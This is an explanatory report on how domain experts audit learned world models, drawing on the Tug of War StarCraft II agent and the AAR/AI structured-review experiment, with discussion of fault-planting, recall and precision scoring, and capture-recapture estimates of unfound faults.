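# How domain experts find faults in learned world models, and what they miss

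## What is a learned world model, and what counts as a fault in it?

A learned world model is trained from data to predict the next state of an environment, usually from the current state and an action. The survey *World Models* (2026) writes this as a function from s(t) and a(t) to s(t+1), often with a predicted reward. Training adjusts the model until its predictions roughly match recorded transitions. Nobody programs in the environment's rules, so the model has whatever regularities training happened to produce. Robots and game-playing programs use such models to compare actions before taking one. Neural networks that forecast the weather are similar but don't take an action as input. Some proposals for AI safety depend on people being able to audit a world model before relying on it.

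World models are defined by what they do, whatever their architecture. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes a world model from a policy, which maps a situation to an action, and from a value function, which estimates how good a situation is by its expected future return. A world model predicts the state that follows an action, and a program can feed that state back in with another action to predict the next one. Hand-written rules can also do this. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, searched ahead using the exact rules of each game. A learned model gets the rules only from its training, so it can be wrong about them in places, and nobody knows in advance where.

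### The game

Most of the direct evidence on how domain experts review a world model comes from one agent, which a group at Oregon State University trained to play Tug of War, a custom map the group designed for the strategy game StarCraft II. The map has two lanes, top and bottom, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Before each 30-second round, both players spend money on buildings in one lane, without seeing each other's choices. Each building then produces one soldier of its type in every later round.

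*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a step-by-step review method adapted from US Army debriefings, lists the building prices. A building for marines costs 50 minerals, one for banelings (which explode on contact) costs 75, and one for immortals (slow, heavy shooters that do great damage to bases) costs 200. Each player receives 100 minerals a round and can buy up to three pylons, each of which adds 75 more. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. Once the troops appear, players cannot control them; the troops walk down the lane and attack what they meet.

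A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's bases. If all four bases still stand after 40 rounds, the owner of the weakest one loses. Each base starts with 2,000 health points and never regains lost points. Fights involve a little chance, as the game's designers note (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020, *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*), so even a perfect player could not predict exactly how many marines will survive a fight.

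### One decision, step by step

The agent works from a short description of the game: the round number, the health of the bases, its own money, the buildings on each side, and how many troops of each type stand in each quarter of each lane. People can read that description too, which makes review by non-programmers possible.

Three learned functions operate on it (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*; Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022, *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*). The action-ranking function quickly scores any action in a given state. The transition function, which is the world model in the strict sense, takes a state and both players' actions and predicts the state 30 seconds later. The evaluation function estimates how the game will end from a given state. It outputs eight probabilities that add up to one, two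 for each of the four bases: the chance that the base falls and the chance that it is the weakest after round 40. The four probabilities for the enemy's bases add up to the agent's chance of winning.

A decision then runs like this.

1. The agent lists every purchase it can afford, anything from tens of options to tens of thousands, scores each one with the action-ranking function and keeps the top 20.
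2. It scores the opponent's options in the same way and keeps the top 10.
3. For each of the 200 pairings, the transition function predicts the state at the next round.
4. From each predicted state the agent goes one level deeper, now with five actions of its own and three of the opponent's. The transition function is working from its own earlier output here, so a mistake at the first level carries over into the second.
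5. The evaluation function scores the states at the far end, the leaves. There can be about 3,000 of them, each a minute of game time ahead.
6. A rule called minimax carries those scores back to the present, and the agent makes the purchase that comes out best.

The search tree is this branching set of possible actions and predicted states. Minimax is a rule for choosing actions against an opponent who wants the opposite of what the agent wants. The agent scores each action by how it turns out if the opponent makes the reply that is worst for the agent, then picks the action with the best score. The value of a state s is V(s) = max over a of min over b of V(T(s, a, b)), where T is the transition function, a is the agent's action, b is the opponent's, and the evaluation function supplies V at the leaves.

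A toy example with invented numbers may help. Buying marines gives a 90% chance of winning if the opponent saves its money and 40% if it builds banelings. Buying immortals gives 70% and 60%. Minimax scores marines at 40 and immortals at 60, so the agent buys immortals. (The rule is a little gloomy for this game, since a real opponent has to choose without seeing the agent's move.)

The action-ranking and evaluation functions come from a single network that learned by playing against earlier versions of the agent. The transition function was trained separately on records of past games. It predicts a single next state even though the fights are partly random, so if the predicted number of surviving marines is off by one, the difference may be due to chance.

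### Two faults

In one tree that Lam and colleagues examined, the agent's bottom base had almost no health left in the state predicted for round 39, but more health in the state predicted for round 40. Luck cannot explain the increase, because a base never regains health. That rule is an invariant, a statement that must hold in every correct prediction, so a single violation is enough to establish a fault in the transition function, and the reviewer does not need to know what happened in the real round 40. Lam and colleagues suspected that the model had too little training data on such states, because by late in training the agent was winning most of its games and rarely had a base close to destruction. If they were right, the fault is systematic, meaning that it will recur across situations in which a base is nearly destroyed.

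In Lam and colleagues' example of an evaluation fault, the search predicts that the agent's own bottom base will have roughly zero health in round 26, which means the game is lost. The search still predicted a round 27, and the evaluation function gave that impossible state some chance of winning. Minimax then passed the score back up the tree, which ranked a line of play that ended in defeat above an arguably better one. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the tree-building procedure may also be partly at fault, because it could have treated the base as destroyed and stopped. Khanna and colleagues later used a starker version, in which they set a base's health to exactly zero by hand while the evaluation still predicted that the agent would destroy both enemy bases.

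Under the stricter definition above, an evaluation function is not part of the world model. The Tug of War studies still count faults in both functions, which seems reasonable because a reviewer sees both in the same tree and may struggle to tell which one went wrong.

### Faults and failures

A fault is an error in what the model has learned. A failure is a visibly bad decision or outcome, which a fault may or may not cause. Khanna and colleagues borrow this distinction from software engineering. They add that a decision is a failure if it is not good enough by the standards of the particular person relying on the agent, even if the agent recovers and wins.

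The engineering paper *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) adds a third term, "error", between "fault" and "failure". A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is what the user experiences. The paper notes that many errors never reach the user. In this vocabulary, one healed base in one predicted state would be an error, and the fault would be whatever in the trained network keeps producing it. Writers on Tug of War use "fault", "bug" or "flaw" for both. This matters little until someone counts faults, because ten healed bases might be ten faults or ten errors from one fault.

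The toy example shows how an agent can act well on a faulty prediction. If a healed base raises the better outcome for marines from 90% to 95%, the worst case for marines is still 40, the agent still buys immortals, and a spectator sees nothing wrong. If the same fault instead raises the worst case from 40 to 80, marines score 80 and the agent makes the wrong purchase. Wang and colleagues call this second kind of error "decision critical" because it changes something the choice depends on, such as the order of the candidate plans. The agent also builds a new tree from the true state every round, so it discards many bad predictions before they can do damage.

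A bad purchase also doesn't prove a fault in the transition function, because the action-ranking function may have discarded the best option before the transition function was applied. Reviewers can mostly set aside the search itself. Minimax is a sound procedure, as Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Value*, so mistakes come from the learned parts. Reviewers can therefore check a tree by checking individual predictions, without following how thousands of them combine.

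### What an average can hide

The agent in *Beyond Value* won 80% to 90% of its games against a range of opponents, yet its trees still contained healing bases. A win rate is an average over the situations that the test games reach. An agent that usually wins seldom reaches round 39 with a dying base, so the model has too little training data to learn that situation well, and the test games rarely expose its mistakes there.

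Average prediction accuracy has the same weakness. The evidence here comes from experiments on other predictive models, without human reviewers. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random has learned nothing about the board, yet it gives a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are almost never full. The researchers also trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models' next turns were valid nearly 100% of the time, but the street map implied by their outputs had roads at impossible angles and flyovers that do not exist, and their route-finding broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

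A model can fit its data while ignoring the action. If the recorded player nearly always did the same thing in a given state, the state alone is enough to predict what came next. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes how a predictor trained on such records can stop using the action altogether. The predictor's average error on similar records would look fine, but it would be useless for comparing two purchases.

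It also matters which part of the state an error affects. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal while irrelevant objects move around. They made models with controlled amounts of noise and compared two whose total error differed by 1%. With the model whose noise was on the irrelevant details, the agent reached the goal 97% of the time. With the other, which had most of its noise on things like the positions of the agent and the key, the agent reached it 37% of the time. These were artificial models in a tiny world, so a gap of this size should not be expected elsewhere.

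Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, tested four types of trained model on four tasks. They split the prediction error into a part shared by all the candidate actions and a part that differs between actions. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the smaller part improved the ranking of actions more than correcting only the larger part. This pattern is not universal, since the opposite correction worked better on two tasks in a separate experiment with a fifth model. Still, the results show that a low average error does not guarantee that a model ranks actions correctly.

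### Who counts as a domain expert

If the averages can miss a systematic fault, somebody has to look at individual predictions. In this report, a domain expert is a person who knows the modelled environment but has no training in machine learning. *Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, 2021) calls such people "domain-knowledgeable users who do not have expertise in AI".

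Counting as a domain expert can require little experience. Khanna and colleagues required at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games and excluded anyone who had taken a class in AI or machine learning. Their participants learned Tug of War itself from a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes. That makes them competent players of the genre, but with far less expertise than a professional forecaster with years at the job. Two other studies of this agent did not use domain experts. The 2021 case study by Lam and colleagues used five of the agent's own developers and designers as reviewers, and the user study in *Beyond Value* recruited seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning and had never seen the game.

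A domain expert can judge a system's choices using knowledge of the particular situation that a developer lacks. Khanna and colleagues imagine a user called Pat, who might be a test pilot deciding when a human should override an automated aircraft, or someone looking after a grandparent with advice from an AI system. Only Pat knows how this aircraft or this grandparent behaves. Several different responses might turn out well, so there is no single correct answer to check the system's choice against. Pat has to decide whether that choice is good enough and when to rely on the system.

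By contrast, a developer who knows a rule, such as that bases never heal, can write a script to search every tree for violations. Khanna and colleagues collected the faults for their experiment in much the same way, because they needed errors that nobody could dispute. Their participants were therefore looking for the kind of fault that a developer could have found without them.

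## How can the recall and precision of fault reports be measured?

Recall is the share of the known faults that a reviewer reports. Precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that point to real faults. Measuring either requires a list of true faults, and nobody has a complete list for a learned model. Researchers therefore collect faults from the model until they have enough for an experiment, or they add faults to the model deliberately.

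### Making the list

Khanna and colleagues wrote scripts that searched the Tug of War agent's predictions for objectively wrong cases, most of which broke a rule of the game. They checked the results by hand and tested them on pilot participants. The final list had ten faults, five in the search tree for round 8 and five in the tree for round 15.

A list of faults collected this way is hard to dispute but narrow. Suppose the transition function always slightly overestimates how well marines do against banelings. Fights involve some chance, so no single prediction would break a rule, and the scripts would flag none of them. Recall measured on this list therefore covers only faults that contradict the rules or a neighbouring prediction. Recall on faults of judgement, such as this one, could be quite different.

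The pilot participants rarely found the subtler faults. If nobody finds any faults, an experiment cannot show that one way of reviewing works better than another (a floor effect), so the researchers made the faults bigger. According to their list, they edited nine of the ten. For example, they set the number of marines in the top lane of one predicted state to 21, when the buildings there could have produced at most four. They left one fault unchanged, a single marine missing from one of three predictions that should have agreed about the top lane. None of the 32 participants who worked without the structured review found it.

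That is only one fault, and Khanna and colleagues saw no pattern linking the size of an exaggeration to people's success. But they accept that the exaggerations probably affected how many faults people found. Both groups saw the same edited trees, so the comparison between them should still be valid. The absolute level of recall is harder to generalize to an unedited agent.

Editing can also change what kind of fault the reviewer is looking at. In three of the ten cases the researchers set a base's health to zero, which made the evaluation shown beside it impossible. The agent itself may never have produced that combination. An evaluation function that is vague about a nearly destroyed base arguably has a different fault from one that ignores a destroyed base, and the second is much easier to spot. (The published list also seems to have two labels the wrong way round. It puts an immortal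 that appears without a building under the evaluation function, and a mistaken chance of winning under the transition function. This makes no difference to scores over all ten faults, but it could shift the separate scores for the two functions a little.)

Researchers can also plant faults from scratch. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces this idea in software engineering to a 1972 proposal by Harlan Mills to plant artificial defects in a program before testing it. The paper also reports the standard objection that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

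Some recent evidence for that objection comes from an experiment on AI judges, with no human reviewers. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) took correct transcripts of an agent handling requests at a simulated customer-support desk and planted one fault in each. One type of fault made the agent stop before it had dealt with the case. A language-model judge told to check every step flagged 44 of 50 of these early stops. When another copy of the model acted as the agent and made its own mistakes, a rule checker caught 13 faulty episodes, all of them early stops, and the judge flagged six. The seven it missed all ended with a reply that read as if the agent had resolved the case, which none of the planted early stops did.

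A compromise is to plant faults modelled on real ones. *GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents find defects in web applications. The researchers reduced 3,595 real bug fixes to 26 patterns, and a language model then wrote defects of those patterns into 20 applications. They replayed the same clicks on a clean copy and a defective copy, and kept a defect only if its symptom appeared in the defective copy alone. People then checked the remaining 103 defects by hand and rejected eight. Planted faults therefore need checking too, because an edit meant to break something may have no visible effect.

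### From reports to scores

In the Tug of War experiment, participants clicked on the part of the tree that looked wrong and described the problem in writing. Each fault was worth two points, one for the correct location and one for a complete description. A partly correct description earned half a point. Deciding whether a description matches a fault takes some judgement, even if the faults themselves are beyond dispute. Two of the researchers separately scored a fifth of the reports, agreed about 81% of the time, and then divided up the rest.

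People often report the same fault several times. To avoid paying twice for one discovery, Khanna and colleagues count only a person's best score on each item. Let B be the set of listed faults, M the points available per fault (here 2), and R(p) the set of reports from person p. Each fault has two items, its location and its description, so there are |B| × M items in all. If r(j) is what report r earned on item j, the person's total is

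S(p) = sum over all items j of [ the largest r(j) among the reports in R(p) ]

and the two measures are

recall(p) = S(p) / (|B| × M)

precision(p) = S(p) / (|R(p)| × M)

The formula takes the best score for each item separately, so a person can earn the location point with one report and the description point with another. The paper's invented example has three faults, A, B and C, worth six points in total.

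| Reviewer | Reports filed | Points earned | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 4 (B and C, both located and described) | 4/6 = 67% | 4/(3 × 2) = 67% |
| Bob | 2 | 1 (A described but not located) | 1/6 = 17% | 1/(2 × 2) = 25% |
| Cindy | 4 | 3 (A located, B located and described) | 3/6 = 50% | 3/(4 × 2) = 38% |

In the paper's data, all four of Cindy's reports mark the location of a real fault. Two of them describe fault B completely, and the other two locate it without describing it. She made no false alarms, so her precision in the ordinary sense would be 100%, but this formula gives her 38% because her repeat reports of B raise the report count without earning new credit. A low precision on this formula can therefore mean that a reviewer was often wrong, often repeated herself, or described faults badly.

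The two formulas also share a numerator, so precision equals recall multiplied by |B| / |R(p)|. With ten listed faults, someone who files 20 reports cannot have precision above 50%, however good the reports are.

The formula can also overstate precision. A single report that correctly locates and describes two faults earns four points, which gives a precision of 4/(1 × 2), or 200%. Something like this could happen in practice, since two of the ten Tug of War faults were in the same predicted state and some participants covered several faults in one report. Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are hard to compare with the simpler ones used elsewhere. A cleaner measure of precision would be the share of reports that point to a real fault, with distinct faults counted only in recall. Cindy would then get 100%, Alice 67% and Bob 50%.

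The same points can be used to score each fault instead of each person. Only one of the three people, Bob, describes fault A, so the recall for that description is 1/3. Precision is harder to define for a single fault, because a report that matches no fault might have been an attempt at any of them. The paper therefore counts such a report against every fault. By this count, seven reports could have been attempts to describe fault B, and two people succeeded, so the precision for that description is 2/7, or 29%.

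### Reports that match nothing on the list

Khanna and colleagues deliberately did not define a fault for their participants, telling them instead, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem." A participant could reasonably report that the agent should have bought a pylon, or report a genuine broken rule that was not among the ten. Neither report would receive credit, but both would count as reports in the precision formula and so lower precision.

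How much this matters depends on how many real faults are missing from the list, and the best evidence on that comes from tests of AI agents. Wang and colleagues, the GUITAR-Bench group, took 20 unmatched reports from each of five agents and checked them by replaying the clicks and reading the source code. For the strongest agent, Claude Code running Opus 5.5, 11 of the 20 reports described real defects that were already in the applications. The lowest count among the five agents was one.

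The official precision of the strongest agent was 31%. If 55% of its unmatched reports were real, its true precision would be nearer 70%. This is a rough calculation, since 20 reports is a small sample and the researchers drew half of it from each of two kinds of application. The same correction would raise the precision of the agent with one real defect in 20 only from 10% to about 15%. An incomplete list of known faults therefore lowers measured precision most for reviewers who are good at finding faults the researchers didn't know about, and those are the reviewers one would want for a learned world model.

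Wang and colleagues dealt with the problem by using recall as their main measure and reporting precision in an appendix. They also audited a sample of the unmatched reports, which seems more informative. Such an audit would take fairly little work in Tug of War, because anyone who knows the rules can check whether a reported prediction breaks one.

A few reports in the Tug of War study described no fault. Participants in the structured-review group could label their reports, and 70 times they used a label meaning there was no problem after all. A careful reviewer's finding that something is sound is useful information, but the scoring gives no credit for it.

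### False alarms and how common faults are

Khanna and colleagues could not calculate a false-alarm rate, which is the share of fault-free items that a reviewer flags. Every participant saw all ten faults, and none had to certify that any part of a tree was sound. Failing to mention a listed fault counted as a miss, but leaving a correct prediction unflagged earned no credit.

Without the false-positive rate, recall can make a reviewer who flags nearly everything look accurate. Mohammadi demonstrates this with 400 support-desk transcripts, 300 with a planted fault and 100 without. One small language model flagged 297 of the 300 faulty transcripts, a recall of 99%, but it also flagged all 100 clean ones.

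In a second, less obvious case, Mohammadi gave a larger model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply to judge. Four of the six types of planted fault left the reply unchanged, for example when the agent paid a refund without first checking whether the customer was eligible. The judge could not detect these faults, because its input was identical to the input for the clean transcript. Its recall on the four types still ranged from 34% to 76%, because it tended to flag some kinds of case and flagged the clean versions just as often.

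Mohammadi pairs every faulty transcript with the clean one it came from and subtracts the flagging rate on clean transcripts from the rate on faulty ones. For the judge that was given only the reply, the difference on those four fault types was zero. When the same model was given all the steps and told to check each one, it flagged all of those faults and none of the 100 clean transcripts, a difference of 100 percentage points.

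The Tug of War scoring is less vulnerable to this problem than a yes-or-no verdict, since participants must describe a fault to earn full marks. But if the rules are read literally, someone who clicked on every state in both trees and wrote nonsense each time would earn all ten location points. Their recall would be 50%, about twice the average of the better of the two groups. Measuring precision would reveal the problem, because with 40 reports it would be 10/(40 × 2), or 12.5%.

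A paired version of the experiment would not be hard to build, because the researchers were already editing health values by hand. They could show one group a tree with a healed base and another group the same tree with the health corrected, then count how many people in each group objected to that state. If the counts were similar, people would be reacting to something other than the fault.

Precision has a further weakness, which is that it depends on how common faults are in the material. Let π be the share of items that contain a fault, r the recall, and f the false-alarm rate. If a reviewer gives one verdict per item, then

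precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In Mohammadi's set, three quarters of the transcripts were faulty. The judge that saw only the reply had a recall of 61% over all the fault types and a false-alarm rate of 33%, which gives a precision of about 85%. If only 5% of transcripts were faulty, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 9%.

The good judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean transcripts, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of transcripts were faulty, its precision would be 55%. When faults are rare, a study needs a lot of fault-free material to show that a reviewer's alarms are worth following up.

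Khanna and colleagues measured precision on material they had enriched with faults. They chose two rounds for the faults in them and cut the trees down to a portion that contained all ten. Participants saw five of the agent's 20 candidate actions. Someone reviewing randomly chosen trees from the same agent would see more correct predictions for each fault, and would presumably raise more false alarms.

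### Estimating how many faults nobody found

Outside an experiment, there is usually no list of the model's faults to check reports against. A team that has asked several people to review a model knows which faults they found, but not how many remain. Capture-recapture estimates that number from the overlap between reviewers' reports. Ecologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch carry the mark.

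Say reviewer A finds five faults, reviewer B finds four, and two faults appear on both lists. B has found two of A's five, or 40%. If B finds 40% of all faults, and that 40% comes to four faults, there must be ten altogether. In general the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each reviewer found and m is the number that both found. Here it gives 5 × 4 / 2 = 10. The two reviewers have found seven different faults between them, so three remain unseen. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, give an equivalent formula that goes straight to the unseen faults. Multiply the number that only A found by the number that only B found, and divide by the number that both found: 3 × 2 / 2 = 3.

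With numbers this small, one extra match changes the estimate a great deal, and with no matches the formula divides by zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. For the example, it gives an estimated total of 6 × 5 / 3 − 1 = 9 faults, two of them unseen.

The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. The second assumption is the bigger problem. For example, a model might have 20 faults, ten easy and ten hard, with each reviewer having an 80% chance of finding each easy fault and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer finds nine faults and 6.5 of these are found by both, so the estimated total is 9 × 9 / 6.5, or about 12.5. Together they have found 11.5, so the estimate implies that about one fault is left, when the real number is 8.5. Even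 though the reviewers worked independently, their findings overlap heavily because the same faults are easy for both, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

The estimate will instead be too high if one reviewer concentrates on the transition function and the other on the evaluation function, because their lists will hardly overlap.

The formula can be tested on Wang and colleagues' GUITAR-Bench results, which also come from AI agents, because the number of planted defects is known. Claude Code found 69 of the 95 defects, and six other agents, pooled together, found 53. All seven missed the same 18. Together they therefore found 77, so 45 defects must have been on both lists. With the pool as the second reviewer, the estimated total is 69 × 53 / 45, or about 81 defects. That would leave four undiscovered, but the actual number was 18.

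The estimate is even less accurate when the reviewers resemble each other. The same researchers ran one of the weaker agents four times. On average, a single run found 25% of the defects and two runs together found 35%. With those averages, the formula gives an estimated total of about 40 defects, fewer than the 43 the four runs found between them.

The evidence from human reviewers comes from software inspection, in which several people separately check a document for defects. The review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the first use of capture-recapture in software inspection to 1992. An early test, *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, found that the method underestimated the number of faults because inspections do not fully meet its assumptions. A correction based on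 earlier experience improved the estimates.

Briand and colleagues ran a larger test on data from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where software professionals had read requirements documents for a cash machine, a parking garage and satellite ground software. Each document contained between 15 and 29 real defects, which the documents' writers had made during development or later work had exposed. Six to eight people had read each version, so the researchers could form every possible team of two to six and compare the estimates from six methods with the known number of defects.

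The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method met the researchers' standard of a typical error of at most 20% and no extreme outliers. With three inspectors, their preferred method was typically 27% too low. Some of the others occasionally gave estimates that were far too high, including one that was 15 times the true number. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), an earlier report on the same data, puts the typical error of the better methods at 5% to 16% with at least four inspectors. Those methods account for some defects being harder to find than others. Also accounting for differences between inspectors improved the estimates little, though the researchers caution that the data came from a very mature working environment, where such differences seemed to matter little.

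El-Emam and Laitenberger are more hopeful about teams of two. They simulated code inspections under 48 sets of conditions and measured how accurate each estimate was and whether it led to the right decision about inspecting the code again. Chapman's estimator did best, and it beat the usual practice of never inspecting again. The two findings are compatible, since an estimate can be somewhat inaccurate and still fall on the right side of the threshold for another inspection. However, a simulation includes only the kinds of difficulty its designers thought of.

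Learned world models pose two further obstacles. First, estimates from the inspection data improved most as the number of defects in a document rose from six to 12, but each Tug of War tree had only five listed faults. Second, someone has to decide when two people have found the same fault. In the NASA data, a defect could show up in several places, so two people merged the duplicates. Merging is harder with a world model. If A objects to a healed base in one predicted state and B objects to a healed base in another, they may have seen two symptoms of one fault in the transition function. Counting these as a match lowers the estimate, and counting them as separate discoveries raises it. Deciding which is right requires knowing what in the network produces the two predictions.

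## How many faults do domain experts find, and does a structured review help?

Only one controlled experiment appears to have measured how many faults domain experts find in a learned world model, and the experts missed most of them. Khanna and colleagues asked strategy-game players to search the Tug of War agent's predictions, which contained ten known faults. Players who searched in their own way were credited with finding 8% of the faults on average, compared with 23% for players who followed a structured review called After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI).

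### The review procedure

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training. A leader asks the team what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and how to do better. Medical teams, transport services and fire crews have since adapted it. Dodge and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit overall, but those studies concerned people reviewing human performance, which differs from finding errors in a neural network's predictions.

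AAR/AI adapts the method for one person who has to decide when to rely on an AI agent. It has seven steps.

1. A facilitator explains the domain and how the review will run.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The reviewer says what should happen next.
4. The reviewer watches the agent's decision and describes what happened.
5. The reviewer explains why it happened, with the help of a display of the agent's reasoning.
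6. The reviewer says what they would change about the decision.
7. After the last decision, the reviewer looks back over all of them.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision under review. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) write that the prediction in step 3 is meant to make reviewers second-guess the agent instead of going along with it. They did not test that step separately.

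The same paper explains why the group thought people needed a procedure. In an earlier experiment, 124 people watched an agent play a simpler game and saw one of two kinds of explanation, both, or neither. People who saw both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than people who saw neither. But in all four groups, success at predicting the agent's next move varied widely from one decision to the next. After a further study, the researchers came to believe that people were using up their energy working out how to use the explanations.

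### Earlier studies of AAR/AI

*Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) introduced the procedure with a qualitative study. The longer paper by Dodge and colleagues covers two studies, one with 11 students and one with 22, none of whom had taken an AI course.

In the study of 11 students, a researcher sat with each one and stopped the game at every third decision to ask the review questions. The students also noted anything good, bad or interesting on index cards. Many said afterwards that the questions had kept their thinking organized, but Dodge (2022) acknowledges in *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* that some found them repetitive. Only one student called the procedure unhelpful, saying that experience with strategy games had already made the agent's behaviour clear. That is one person's opinion, but it raises the possibility that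 the review helps less when people know the domain well.

Several students were also sure from the display that the agent had a long-term plan, such as destroying one particular base, but its search tree reached only two rounds ahead.

In the study of 22 students, half saw only the agent's possible actions and a score for each, while the other half also saw the states the agent predicted. Students who saw the predicted states made 48 statements that drew on the display, nine of which reported faults. The others made 20, four of which reported faults. Even the students who saw the predicted states averaged fewer than one fault report each over seven decisions. Everyone in both studies used AAR/AI, so neither study could show whether the review itself made any difference.

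### How the experiment worked

Khanna and colleagues therefore compared people who used the review with people who did not. They recruited 65 people who had at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games and had taken no course in AI or machine learning. About two thirds were students, and the median age was 24. They used a coin flip to assign people to the structured group (33 people) or the unstructured group (32 people).

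The COVID-19 pandemic had closed the laboratory, so participants joined from home over video calls. *Doing Remote Controlled Studies with Humans* (Dikkala, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team kept some control over the conditions. They built the whole task into a web page, put quiz questions in the tutorial to check attention, and watched a live dashboard for signs that someone had stopped working. Sessions averaged two participants. The team had planned the experiment using the results of an earlier qualitative study with 17 people.

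Each session lasted two hours. After the tutorial, participants watched a replay of a game they knew the agent would lose. The replay stopped at rounds 8 and 15. Each time, participants predicted the agent's next purchase, watched what it bought, and then searched part of its search tree for problems. They could spend 10 to 40 minutes on each decision. Both groups saw the same game and the same trees. Each tree contained five of the ten faults. The groups differed in the following ways.

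| Stage | Unstructured group | Structured group |
|---|---|---|
| After watching the purchase | Said what the agent had done | Also said why, and what they would change |
| For each problem found in the tree | Marked its location and severity, and described it | Marked its location and their certainty, then said what was wrong, why it happened and what should change |
| Labels | None | Could give each problem a label in their own words |
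| Order of search | Moved freely around the tree | Chose any row, but had to finish it before starting another and could not change it later |

The unstructured group still had some guidance. Its members had the same tutorial, made the same predictions and described each purchase, which amounts to steps 1 to 4 of AAR/AI. The experiment therefore tests what the later questions, the labels and the row rule add. Someone given the search tree with no guidance might do worse than the unstructured group.

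### What the two groups found

Khanna and colleagues scored each fault out of two points, one for its location and one for its description. The table shows the average for each group.

| Measure | Structured group | Unstructured group |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall, all ten faults | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Recall, evaluation function | 20.8% | 7.5% |
| Recall, transition function | 25.8% | 8.6% |
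| Precision, all ten faults | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The difference in recall is hard to attribute to chance. The structured group earned credit for 1.5 more faults per person, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 2.2 faults, calculated from the published standard deviations. Its recall was significantly higher for both functions, and a larger share of its members found each of the ten faults.

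The evidence on precision is weaker. The difference was 6.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from almost zero to about 12.5 (p = 0.046). Neither function showed a significant difference on its own.

People in the structured group each filed about 6.9 more reports and earned about one extra fault's worth of credit for every four and a half extra reports. That is better than the unstructured group's rate of one fault's worth of credit for roughly every eight reports. At the unstructured group's rate, 13.2 reports would have earned credit for about 1.7 faults, but the structured group earned credit for 2.3. By this rough calculation, a little over half of the improvement came from filing more reports and the rest from earning more credit per report.

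The number of new faults found per report should fall as people file more reports, because some reports will repeat faults already found. The structured group also used its labels 70 times, or about twice per person, to say that something was not a problem. If those entries count among the 13.2 reports per person, each participant made only about 11 real complaints on average.

Recall varied a lot from person to person, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points in the structured group and 10.5 in the unstructured group. Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2021) credits the structured review with "greater consistency" as well as more faults found, but the structured group's recall was more consistent only when the spread is measured relative to each group's average.

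Dodge, Anderson and colleagues report the result under a heading that begins "High recall", but 23% is high only by comparison with 8%. On average, users of the review still missed more than three quarters of the faults, even though the researchers had deliberately made most of the faults easier to see.

### "Almost six times as likely"

According to the experiment's abstract, the advantage is much higher, and users of the review are "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault. This claim is based on an odds ratio of 5.9, which is not a ratio of probabilities.

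The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 50% chance gives odds of 1. Multiplying those odds by six raises the chance to 6/7, or about 86%, which is less than double the original chance.

An odds ratio is closer to the ratio of probabilities when events are rare, but the two still differ. A reviewer with an 8% chance of finding a fault has odds of 0.08/0.92, or 0.087. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 5.9 gives odds of 0.51, or a 34% chance, about four times the original. Average recall rose by a factor of only 2.9, and an odds ratio calculated from the two averages would be 3.5.

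The published figure seems to be higher because it averages the odds ratios of separate faults. This average depends heavily on the faults that hardly anyone in the unstructured group found. If only one of the 32 people found a fault, a second finder would roughly halve its odds ratio. One fault has no odds ratio because nobody in that group found it. "About three times as much credit" is a safer summary.

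### Why the review might have helped

The experiment shows that the package as a whole helped, but not which part was responsible. The row rule might have produced most of the improvement by making people look at places they would otherwise have skipped. The question about why a problem happened might have helped people turn a vague suspicion into a report that earned full marks. Separating these explanations would require giving some groups only the row rule and others only the questions.

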